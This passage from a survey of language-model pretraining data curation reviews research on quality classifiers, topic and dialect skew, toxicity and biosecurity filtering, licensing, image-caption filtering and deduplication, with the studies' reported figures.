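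FineWeb-Edu's selection made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, raising perplexity by 2.6. The matched mix raised it by only 0.8 while recovering 84% of the average gain on the tests. Choosing individual pages therefore accounted for most of the rise in perplexity but only about a sixth of the test gain.

These percentages are imprecise because FineWeb-Edu's whole gain is only 2.6 points. If one model's average shifted by half a point through chance, the 84% would change by about 19 percentage points. Matching only the topics recovered 29% of the gain and matching only the formats recovered 33%, which add up to well below 84%. Either the combination of topic and format matters, or chance played a part. The contrast between 84% and 35% is large enough to take seriously, but it may not hold exactly for much larger models.

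### Two classifiers that rarely agree

FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers would pick mostly the same pages if they measured the same thing. Su and colleagues ran both on one Common Crawl snapshot, and 11.4 million documents got a high rating from at least one.

| Rated high by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
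| DCLM's classifier only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

The two lists differ in length, so their overlap could not have exceeded about 70% even if one had contained all of the other. It is therefore fairer to compare the overlap with chance. DCLM's classifier gave a high rating to 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated high. In a larger sample, DCLM's classifier gave high ratings to 11% of all tokens, so the two agree roughly twice as often as they would at random, which is still weak agreement.

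FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's had only 368 websites in common among the thousand from which each selected the most pages. Blogs hosted on wordpress.com were the largest source for both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also selected many pages from Britannica, dictionary sites and the websites of NASA and the US National Institutes of Health, while DCLM's selected more from LiveJournal, IMDb and a fan fiction site.

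Despite this, models trained on the two selections performed similarly. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, and they averaged 59.0 over ten tests with FineWeb-Edu's selection and 58.4 with DCLM's. A developer can't defend either selection as "the high-quality part of the web" when a largely different one does about as well. For the same reason, a low score from one classifier is weak evidence that a page is useless.

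NVIDIA's team used the disagreement between classifiers to keep more text. They combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own and gave each page its best rank from the three. Together the classifiers rated 25% of tokens high, compared with 9% to 14% for each one alone. Combining them reduced the skew of each filter without lowering test scores, and the resulting model averaged 59.4.

Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar view of "quality" with a different test. They argued that truly cleaner text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should sometimes predict even messy text better than a model trained on messy text does. They saw this effect when they mixed clean and deliberately damaged documents, but not when they compared pages that a quality classifier had scored high and low. They concluded that the scores mostly reflect style and subject.

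### The same scale in Romanian

Developers working in other languages have borrowed FineWeb-Edu's method, but it does not always produce the same mix of topics. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) applied FineWeb-Edu's educational scale to the Romanian part of FineWeb2. They had a 12-billion-parameter model rate more than a million texts, trained a small Romanian classifier on the ratings, and kept texts that scored at least 3.5. The classifier also labelled each text with one of WebOrganizer's topics, so they could compare the result with English.

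Before filtering, the Romanian and English corpora had broadly similar mixes of topics, though the Romanian one had more finance, health and politics and the English one had more software and education. After filtering, the Romanian corpus had noticeably less science and technology than the English one, and more finance and food. Food and dining had started with about the same share in both languages, but the Romanian filter increased it and the English filter reduced it.

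The English results showed the opposite pattern for food. We can't tell whether the difference comes from the pages, since Romanian food sites may explain more, or from the model that rated them. The measurements are also rough. One student labelled the 100 texts that the team used to choose a rating model. The chosen model's educational scores typically differed from the student's by about a point on the five-point scale, and its topic labels matched the student's 69% of the time. The English topic labels came from a different classifier, which alone could create some of the gap.

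Negoiță and colleagues continued training one copy of an existing 7-billion-parameter model on filtered Romanian text and another on unfiltered text. The copy trained on filtered text did better on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, though they ran each experiment only once. All three tests were translated into Romanian from English, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the filtered corpus kept what Romanians know about Romania.

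### When a skewed mix is a fault

The web's mix of subjects is not a neutral standard. In the cleaned web text that Wettig and colleagues labelled, product pages made up 11.5% of tokens and question-and-answer forums 0.8%, and there is no reason to think those shares match what people need from a chatbot. A company building a science tutor, for example, would be right to include a larger share of science text and a smaller share of shopping pages.

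Some kinds of text also seem to teach a model more than others. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared models that were each trained on one kind of text. How-to guides, descriptions and opinion pieces produced the best of these models, while song lyrics, machine translations and promotional text produced some of the worst. A filter that cuts adverts and keeps tutorials therefore does what a developer would want.

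A small share of a corpus can still be a large amount of text. Fashion and beauty made up 0.3% of FineWeb-Edu's selection in the WebOrganizer analysis, which would be about 4 billion tokens in a corpus of 1.3 trillion. Removal is also not always harmful. Lucy and colleagues point out that some website owners would rather keep their work out of training data, although a filter that counts words cannot identify those owners.

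The objection is that developers call these filters measures of quality and then use them to build models for everyone. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 56.0 on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, compared with 57.5 for one trained on random pages. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes of pages and used their scores to predict the best mix for each test. The predicted mix for MMLU had over six times the usual share of science and almost no fashion. The mix for HellaSwag had half the usual science, twice the fashion and nearly six times as many tutorials.

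They then chose a mix that suited both tests and applied FineWeb-Edu's classifier separately within each category, so that fashion pages were compared only with other fashion pages. The HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5, and the average over nine tests rose from 54.2 to 56.2. The researchers had tuned the mix to two of the nine tests, so the average slightly overstates the improvement. Still, the original skew was partly a mistake by the developers' own standard, benchmark scores. The 512 small models took about 360 hours on an H100 chip, as much computing as two of the study's ordinary training runs.

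*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that quality filtering of web text left models weaker on computer code, and that adding code chosen for its variety partly reversed this. In *Register Always Matters*, the model trained on the full mix beat every model trained on a single kind of text, and the one trained on news did much worse than the one trained on narrative writing in general. This casts doubt on the older classifiers that ranked news sites highest.

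A developer's stated aim can show whether some removals are mistakes. A language filter is supposed to keep English, so dropping English pages because they contain Malaysian place names is a mistake. FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted its preference for science, but anyone who reuses the classifier for a general chatbot has to justify that preference. The aim gives less guidance about home inspectors' and wedding planners' pages, because no common benchmark would show their absence. Developers who know what their filters remove could reasonably disagree about whether that absence matters.

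Checking which topics a filter removes need not take much computation. *CuraWeb* (2026), another web corpus, uses one model to assign each page its quality scores and topic in a single pass. Its developers can then see how a filter treats a small field, such as a specialised branch of science, and change how often they draw pages from it.

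## Experiments that rewrite texts or retrain models

An audit can show which pages a filter removes, but not why a page scored low or whether removing it makes a model worse. Researchers can investigate the score by changing one feature of a page and running the filter again. They can measure the effect on a model with an ablation, an experiment in which they train otherwise identical models with and without one component, such as the filter.

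### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and told a 72-billion-parameter model to make each one look like a Wikipedia article without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones that NVIDIA built for Nemotron-CC.

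| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or less to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% or 7% |
| NVIDIA, imitating Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NVIDIA, imitating Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its main text. FineWeb-Edu normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so if pages were similar in length, the newly admitted ones would enlarge the selection by two-thirds or more.

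The researchers repeated the FineWeb-Edu test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in every area. The classifier's tendency to score science and history pages higher therefore can't explain the effect.

Some of the rise may be deserved. FineWeb-Edu's prompt gives points for coherence, and a teacher might also prefer a page without adverts or stray menu text. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so a rewrite that cuts a cluttered opening also fits more of the substance within that limit. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewriting model must have made some errors. They also didn't test another tidy style, such as a clear blog post, so we can't tell how far the classifier favours Wikipedia's style in particular rather than tidiness in general.

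The average rise of 0.3 points would not get the choir post through the filter if it scored 1. But near the threshold, a page written like an encyclopedia can pass while another page with the same information fails. Someone who wanted to plant propaganda in a training corpus could also write it in this style.

The researchers then checked whether the problem came from the small classifier or from the large model whose ratings it imitates. Master's students scored 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, with three students scoring each page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a close successor to the model that the FineWeb team used. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages could be smaller. Still, at least some of the overscoring of these pages seems to come from the large model, and a classifier that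 imitated it more closely would not remove that part.

### What filters add to test scores

Rewriting tests show what a score responds to, but a developer could reasonably accept a crude score if it produced better models, and the ablations show that it does. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data, with different random samples and starting values, and averaged the results. Besides the 11-point gain on ARC, the educational filter raised accuracy on the MMLU exam from 33% to 37% after 350 billion tokens of training. Guessing gets 25%, so the margin over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12.

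*DataComp-LM* (DCLM) compared several types of quality filter on the same pool of web text, already filtered with hand-written rules. Models with 1.4 billion parameters had a core score of 27.5 without a quality filter, 29.0 with a perplexity filter and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. When models with 7 billion parameters were trained on 276 billion tokens, the one trained on DCLM's selection scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

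The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, adding collections of code and mathematics to the filtered web text. It scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the previous best model built on open data, using 40% less computation. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation as the team's model. These savings are too large to dismiss, although the models differ in more than their filters, so the comparison shows the effect of filtering less clearly than an ablation would.

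To check whether the filter had favoured pages containing the test questions, the DCLM team deleted the matching passages it could find for MMLU and HellaSwag and trained again. Both scores rose slightly, MMLU from 51.8% to 52.7% and HellaSwag from 77.9% to 78.4%. The team also checked whether small experiments predict larger ones. Across ten ways of selecting data, the scores of models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with 7 billion. For models with 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.98.

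Filtering lets a university or a small company build a model that it couldn't otherwise afford. The people whose pages the filter removed may also benefit from a chatbot that answers more of their questions correctly. Anyone who wants to loosen a filter to make it fairer has to weigh the loss of these benefits.

### What the same models lose

Penedo and colleagues also measured how well the models from their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu experiments predict many kinds of text. The table gives some of the results as perplexities, where lower values mean better predictions.

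| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +8% |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Wikipedia on sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 | +30% |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

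The last two rows compare models trained with and without a filter that removes most AAL, which the dialect audits did not do. Without the educational filter, perplexity was 2.5 times as high on the African American tweets as on the white-aligned ones, and the filter raised that ratio to 3.0.

Most of the damage is to informal writing in general, since the rise for white-aligned tweets is about four-fifths as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the rise for African American ones. Some of the dialect labels will be wrong, because the tweets come from the project behind the error-prone dialect detector. A model that predicts a dialect badly may also still understand a question written in it, especially after its developer has trained it on conversations. Even so, the result supports the prediction by Dodge and colleagues that removing a group's language makes models worse at it. Scores on MMLU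 and ARC only improved, so a developer who checked just those benchmarks would have missed the damage.

### Why filtering helps

Nait Saada and colleagues found that one explanation of quality classifiers is largely wrong. Developers often say that a classifier finds web pages like those in the reference set, which implies that they would train on the reference set itself if it were big enough.

The ideal classifier's score, R(x) / (R(x) + W(x)), compares a kind of page's share of the reference set with its share of the web. The score decides which kinds pass, but their proportions in the final corpus depend on the web alone:

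share of kind x in the selection = W(x) / (sum of W over all the kinds that pass).

Suppose the web contains four kinds of page and the developer keeps the top 10%.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Score | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 50% | 1% | 0.98 | 10% |
| News | 30% | 9% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Blogs | 20% | 30% | 0.40 | 0% |
| Spam | 0% | 60% | 0.00 | 0% |

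The selected text barely resembles the reference set. It is nearly all news and contains no blogs, although blogs made up a fifth of the "good" examples. But it no longer contains spam, which may be enough to improve the model.

Nait Saada and colleagues saw this pattern in models of 350 million parameters. With two of their reference sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions, yet models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. They then divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at the bottom tenth. In effect, the classifier had also filtered the reference set, discarding the parts that looked like ordinary web pages.

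They also tested whether a large enough reference set would make filtering unnecessary. They selected the top 20% of a web corpus, which gave them more text than they could use, and treated it as a new reference set. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1% on the ARC questions. They then trained a classifier to recognise the set and kept the 1% of pages it scored highest. A model trained on those pages scored 53.8%.

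A rival method selects web pages so that their mix matches the reference set as closely as possible. When the reference set was a large collection of machine-written answers, the resulting models predicted that collection better but did worse on the ARC questions. The method worked well when the ARC questions themselves were the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale, and they advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. Their results support the conclusion better than the advice, because with most reference sets, accuracy kept improving as the filter became stricter, long after the worst pages had gone. Subject matter also contributes, since Wettig and colleagues recovered most of FineWeb-Edu's average gain by copying its mix of topics and formats.

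The formula implies that adding a kind of writing to the reference set may fail to protect it if it is common, as happened with the blogs in the table, but should work much better if it is rare. For example, if AAL made up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the pool, an ideal classifier would score it at 0.91.

### Whether large models need protection from junk

If filters help by removing bad text, their value depends on how much harm bad text does. Mohri and colleagues, whose larger models eventually did better with no filter, tested this by adding two kinds of junk to a sample of 670 million tokens: strings of invented words made from random letters, and extra web pages with their words shuffled.

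Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with any amount of either. At 330 million parameters the gap narrowed, and after about 11 billion tokens of training the model did better with most amounts of shuffled text than without it. When the experiment ended, it still did worse only with the largest amount, eight times as much junk as real text. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "capital" near each other, so a large model can learn something from it.

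The researchers explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose the data contain k separate patterns and a model has room for r of them. Its lowest possible error is then

noise + σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(k),

where σ²(j) is the importance of the jth strongest pattern, which depends partly on how common it is. A small model with room for few patterns can lose a rare but useful one because common junk takes the space. A large model has room for both, so the sum disappears and only noise remains. If real language models behave like this, cheap small models have the most to gain from a filter.

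False statements are more dangerous than gibberish because a model can't store "the capital of France is Copenhagen" separately from the truth. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages on four MMLU subjects (world religions, astronomy, biology and medical genetics) and had a language model judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the correct answers. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one, but the ratio could be much worse for topics such as diets or elections.

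Unfiltered text outperforms filtered text only with more training than most developers can afford. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested the choice these developers face, using German, which has less available text than English. At every model size and training budget tested, several passes over a small, strictly filtered set beat one pass over a larger, less filtered one. The result extends the case for filtering beyond English, although performance could still fall for particular dialects or regions even as the average improves.

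### Regional and cultural knowledge

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses between countries. They translated about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text and kept the top 10% of pages in each language.

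They tested the resulting models on INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions from local school, university and professional exams.

| Model size | Where training used the filtered text | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu version | DCLM version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Throughout | 28.2% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 3 billion | Final stage | 30.1% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| 8 billion | Final stage | 38.0% | 38.2% | 38.6% |

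Filtering did not lower scores at any size, and they rose slightly. This is evidence against the fear that applying an English idea of quality necessarily removes other countries' knowledge from a corpus.

A loss of knowledge would have been hard to detect with this test, though. The only model trained entirely on filtered text scored barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model had more to lose, but it had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the filtered text, which made up only 0.7% of its training.

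The other benchmark, CulturalBench, tests knowledge of customs such as food and etiquette in different countries. The largest model scored 57.6% before its final training stage and 61.6% after training on the FineWeb-Edu version. It reached 61.4% with an existing multilingual filter and 59.3% with a classifier trained only on English pages. Sabolčec and colleagues didn't include a model finished on unfiltered text, so it's unclear from these figures whether filtering lowered the scores. Results for single countries are very rough. With the FineWeb-Edu version, the score for France fell from 64.3% to 57.1%, which would fit a drop from 9 right answers to 8 on a set of 14 questions.

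These results are compatible with the audits. The filter kept the same share of every language, so it could not favor one language over another, whereas the audits found gaps between writers of the same language. The exam questions also cover the kind of knowledge that an educational filter is most likely to keep, so they would not reveal that a model had lost a village's history or a dialect's grammar. Sabolčec and colleagues say that their adaptation adds no bias if the English classifier has none, but the audits give good reason to doubt that it is unbiased.

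### Removing toxic text

Developers remove toxic text so that models will be less likely to reproduce it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered this way were worse at recognising toxic language and at answering questions in most subject areas. Li, Chen and colleagues recount this finding in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025).

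Li and colleagues asked whether toxic text in the training data could help a developer build a politer model after later training. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the data. They held the amount of C4 constant so that any change would come from the added posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

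| Method | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model was more toxic to begin with but much easier to correct. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model and still better at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the C4 model's, so a developer would probably choose a milder setting. Above 10%, adding more 4chan posts made the steered models more toxic again.

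Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. They describe the overlap with the formula

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is an arrow of length 1 that marks a concept's direction inside the model. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Steering away from an entangled concept disturbs its neighbours too. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it. In the real models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from internal activity more accurately after training on 4chan posts.

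The experiment weakens the simplest argument for toxicity filters, but it doesn't justify dropping them. People who download a freely available model may not apply the steering, and without it the 4chan model was the worse of the two. The experiment also provides little evidence about the harmless pages that such filters remove by mistake. The researchers added 4chan posts but didn't restore any of the AAL text or pages about gay and lesbian life that C4's list of banned words had already removed.

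### A filter chosen openly for safety

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a freely downloadable model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, rather than have it learn such material well enough to avoid it. Anyone can retrain a downloadable model, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

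Their filter has two stages, which keeps it cheap:

1. Software looks for words on a blocklist that a large language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Pages with fewer than two of these words stay in the corpus without further checks, which clears about 92% of them.
2. A small neural classifier reads the remaining pages and removes those that score above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours.

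O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text about dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about that biology, and they resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filter is only a partial defence, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

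This result is compatible with the 4chan experiment. A model can hardly reconstruct missing laboratory facts from general knowledge, but it can learn rudeness from very little text. Whether removing text works may therefore depend on whether the developer wants to prevent the model from knowing something or from behaving in a certain way.

O'Brien and colleagues are also unusually clear that they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the threshold rule, this means setting a, the harm of keeping a bad page, well above b, the harm of losing a good one. They compared a strict version of the filter with a milder one. For the final stage of training, the strict version used the blocklist alone and removed 9.36% of documents, while the milder version added the classifier and removed 4.96%. Adding the classifier therefore kept nearly half of the documents that the blocklist caught.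 For the main stage, both versions used the blocklist alone, so the models probably lost a good deal of harmless biology too. In the milder version, the team made up for the removals in the final stage with science texts that had passed the classifier.

### Open licences and publishers' opt-outs

Legal rules can restrict a corpus as much as a classifier can. In 2025, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 at the same size and with similar amounts of computation. Developers can therefore match at least the 2023 Llama models of that size without using text whose owners haven't given permission.

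Restricting the data to openly licensed text still changes the mix of sources. Government documents, research papers and computer code often carry open licences, while personal blogs rarely do. The Common Pile models were relatively strong on knowledge and code but weaker on HellaSwag, which tests everyday situations. The choir post would be left out for a reason unrelated to its quality. A blog post is under copyright unless its author says otherwise, and a retired bus driver is unlikely to have added an open licence.

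In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025. The models hardly differed in general knowledge, but leaving out the major biomedical publishers lowered scores in biomedicine. General facts appear on many websites, so models can still learn them when some sites opt out, but specialist findings may be available from only a few. The result for general knowledge may also be out of date, since new domains on Cloudflare now block AI crawlers by default.

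### English-only captions for images

Image models provide a clearer case of a filter that raises scores on the usual tests but harms particular groups. Developers often keep only pictures with English captions. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget and colleagues compared this practice with training on captions in all languages. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO, two standard benchmarks built largely from Western pictures, but worse on pictures from poorer households and on tests of cultural knowledge, such as recognising landmarks around the world.

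A model trained first on the worldwide data and then briefly on English captions kept much of its cultural knowledge and still did well on the standard tests, so much of the conflict between these two goals was avoidable. A developer who had trained models only on one dataset or the other would have thought they had to choose.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues studied the question at a much larger scale in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-caption pairs improved results only a little on the standard Western benchmarks but more on tests of cultural diversity. Even with a pool of 100 billion pairs, a common quality filter, which keeps pairs whose captions closely match their pictures, reduced the models' cultural diversity.

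## Studies of deduplication and length limits

Deduplication and length limits can change what a model learns, though they look more neutral than a quality classifier because they ignore a page's topic and writing quality. They affect some kinds of text more than others, because people and machines copy some kinds far more often and some kinds of document are much longer than the rest.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

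Suppose two newspapers print the same 400-word agency report about a flood, and the second adds 40 words from a local councillor at the end. The fingerprints used for exact deduplication would not match. MinHash, the usual method for finding near-copies, works like this in FineWeb:

1. The program lists every run of five consecutive words in each story. The first story has 396 runs. The second has 436, including all 396 from the first.
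2. The similarity of the two stories is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in either, here 396/436, or 91%. Calculating this for every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the program estimates it.
3. A formula called a hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program keeps only the lowest number from each story. The lowest number overall is equally likely to come from any of the 436 runs, and both stories have it if it comes from one of the 396 they share. Their lowest numbers therefore match with a probability of 91%.
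4. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions and sorts each story's 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight.
5. If all eight numbers match in at least one group, the program treats the stories as copies.

For two texts with similarity s, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

| Words the second paper adds | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 80% | 92% |
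| 200 | 66% | 42% |
| 400 | 50% | 5% |

FineWeb then keeps a random copy, so 100 words of the second paper's own interviews would have a 46% chance of disappearing from the corpus. Penedo and colleagues also group chains of matches. If story A matches B and B matches C, they keep only one of the three, even if A and C do not match.

A second check can catch mistaken matches. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) compared each suspected pair token by token and counted them as duplicates only if they were more than 80% alike. Reflection uses a similar check for Beam, but skips the full comparison for some very long documents and highly repetitive groups to limit computation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the team accepts "some false positives at scale" in return for speed.

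### Whether repetition is waste or a recommendation

Developers who keep only one copy of each document treat repetition as waste. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) defends this view by stating that repeated documents "add no new knowledge". But people also copy speeches, prayers and recipes because they value them. After deduplication, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has no more weight in the training data than an advert of the same length that appeared once.

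*K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model, gives a different reason for deduplication. Its developers remove copies first and then choose how often the model trains on each text, so that this doesn't depend on how many copies are on the web.

The number of copies of a text is a poor measure of how much people value it. In C4, Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage about wedding decorations 61,036 times, and one group of 250,933 near-identical pages. Much of the repeated text was machine-made, such as flight adverts that differed only in their cities and dates. Near-copies were more common in a news corpus, making up 13.6% of articles compared with 3% of pages in C4. Often several sites had carried the same news story, so some of those repeats probably do reflect an editor's choice.

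The case for removing copies is still strong. Lee and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without deduplication, then had them generate text without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, the model copied 1.9% of its output tokens from that corpus, counting only passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-copies reduced this to 0.19%, and removing repeated passages to 0.14%. Models trained on deduplicated data also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation, but noted that methods fast enough for a large corpus miss some copies.

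Newer models are still more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave Olmo 3 the beginnings of passages from its training data. The model reproduced the continuation in 2.8% of attempts if the passage occurred at least ten times in the data, 0.9% if it occurred two to nine times, and 0.2% if it occurred once. The last figure is based on only 86 passages.

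Lee and colleagues named one disadvantage of deduplication but did not investigate any. Many pages repeat the same line crediting a source, so a tool that deletes repeated passages could remove the credit and leave the content.

### Why removing more copies made FineWeb worse

FineWeb combines 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all of them, working from newest to oldest. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. Models trained on the remaining text scored little better than models trained without deduplication. When the team instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them matched the scores of models trained on RefinedWeb.

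To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the first method had kept from a 2013 snapshot, and another on text that it had removed, after deduplicating that text within the snapshot. The second model did better. The surviving text contained more adverts and lists of keywords, probably because useful pages tend to stay online, so newer snapshots also contained them and the program deleted the 2013 copies. Spam that soon vanished had no later copy, so it stayed in the corpus.

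Most of these repeats come from the crawler saving the same web addresses again, not from people copying one another. Keeping only one page per address removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens and lowered test scores. Deduplicating each snapshot separately therefore gives extra weight to pages that stay online for years and that the crawler revisits. Because Common Crawl sets its priorities partly by links, well-linked sites probably benefit more than a little-known personal blog.

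The test runs were also too short to show the full harm of keeping repeats. They used 350 billion tokens, under 2% of the corpus's 20 trillion, so a page saved in all 96 snapshots would appear about twice on average. In a run on the whole corpus, it would appear 96 times.

### How FineWeb2 restores some of the weight

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues removed duplicate pages across all snapshots within each language, but recorded how many copies of each remaining page they had found. They later repeated some pages, a step they call rehydration. To decide how many times to repeat each page, they checked how often their text-filtering rules removed pages with different numbers of copies. In most of the languages they checked, the rules removed unique pages and the most-copied pages most often, and those in between least often.

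They gave a weight of 10 to the copy count with the lowest removal rate, a weight of 1 to any count with a removal rate above the overall average, and weights in between to the rest. For example, suppose the rules remove 40% of all pages, but only 20% of those with five copies and 30% of those with 50. A page with five copies would get a weight of 10 and appear ten times in the training data. If the weights followed a straight-line scale, a page with 50 copies would appear five or six times.

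An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues gave pages more weight the more copies they had, up to ten repeats for pages with over 1,000 copies. Penedo and colleagues, who describe the scheme in their FineWeb2 paper, objected that the most-copied pages are generally worse. The FineWeb2 scheme generally raised test scores, even in languages where removing copies had brought little or no gain.

The researchers did not measure how this weighting affects bias or diversity. A choir post that nobody had copied would usually count once, while a moderately copied page could count ten times. The weights also depend on the same kind of text rules that remove many photographers' portfolios and shop pages.

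### How recall depends on the number of documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) compared how accurately models answered factual questions with how many training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the researchers found both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to be competitive on questions with little support in the training data. Letting a model look up documents reduced the problem, although AI search tools may shorten the pages they retrieve.

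A later study found a similar pattern with a different test. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models supply scholarly references, and checked more than 8,900 of them automatically. The quality of recall rose along an S-shaped curve with

z = a + b × log(parameters) + c × log(topic frequency),

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Within limits, then, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families. Topic frequency is a broader measure than the number of documents that state a fact, so the study supports the earlier result without repeating it exactly.

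*MemoReason* (2026) tested how well a version of Olmo 3 reasoned about documents before and after their real names were replaced with invented ones. If familiarity helps, performance should have dropped most on documents whose names were common in the training data, but there was no clear relationship between how common the names were and how much performance changed (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero). The test measured reasoning about a text provided to the model, so it does not contradict the findings on recall.

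None of these studies counted reprints separately from independent accounts, though the difference matters for deduplication. *Facts in Stats* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial facts, that models could recall a fact after later training only if they had first been trained on several wordings of it, not just one wording repeated. If that holds for web text, removing nine reprints of a flood report should harm recall little, while a quality filter that removes nine independent accounts could harm it a lot. More capable models may gain less from the extra accounts, since *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that texts with similar meanings have increasingly similar effects on training as models improve.

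### Removing images with similar meanings

Some developers remove images that show similar things, even if the files share no pixels. They need a rule for choosing which images to keep from each group of similar ones. Suppose a group contains 70 pictures of male doctors and 30 of female doctors. A rule that ignores gender but favours one kind of picture could still keep only pictures of men.

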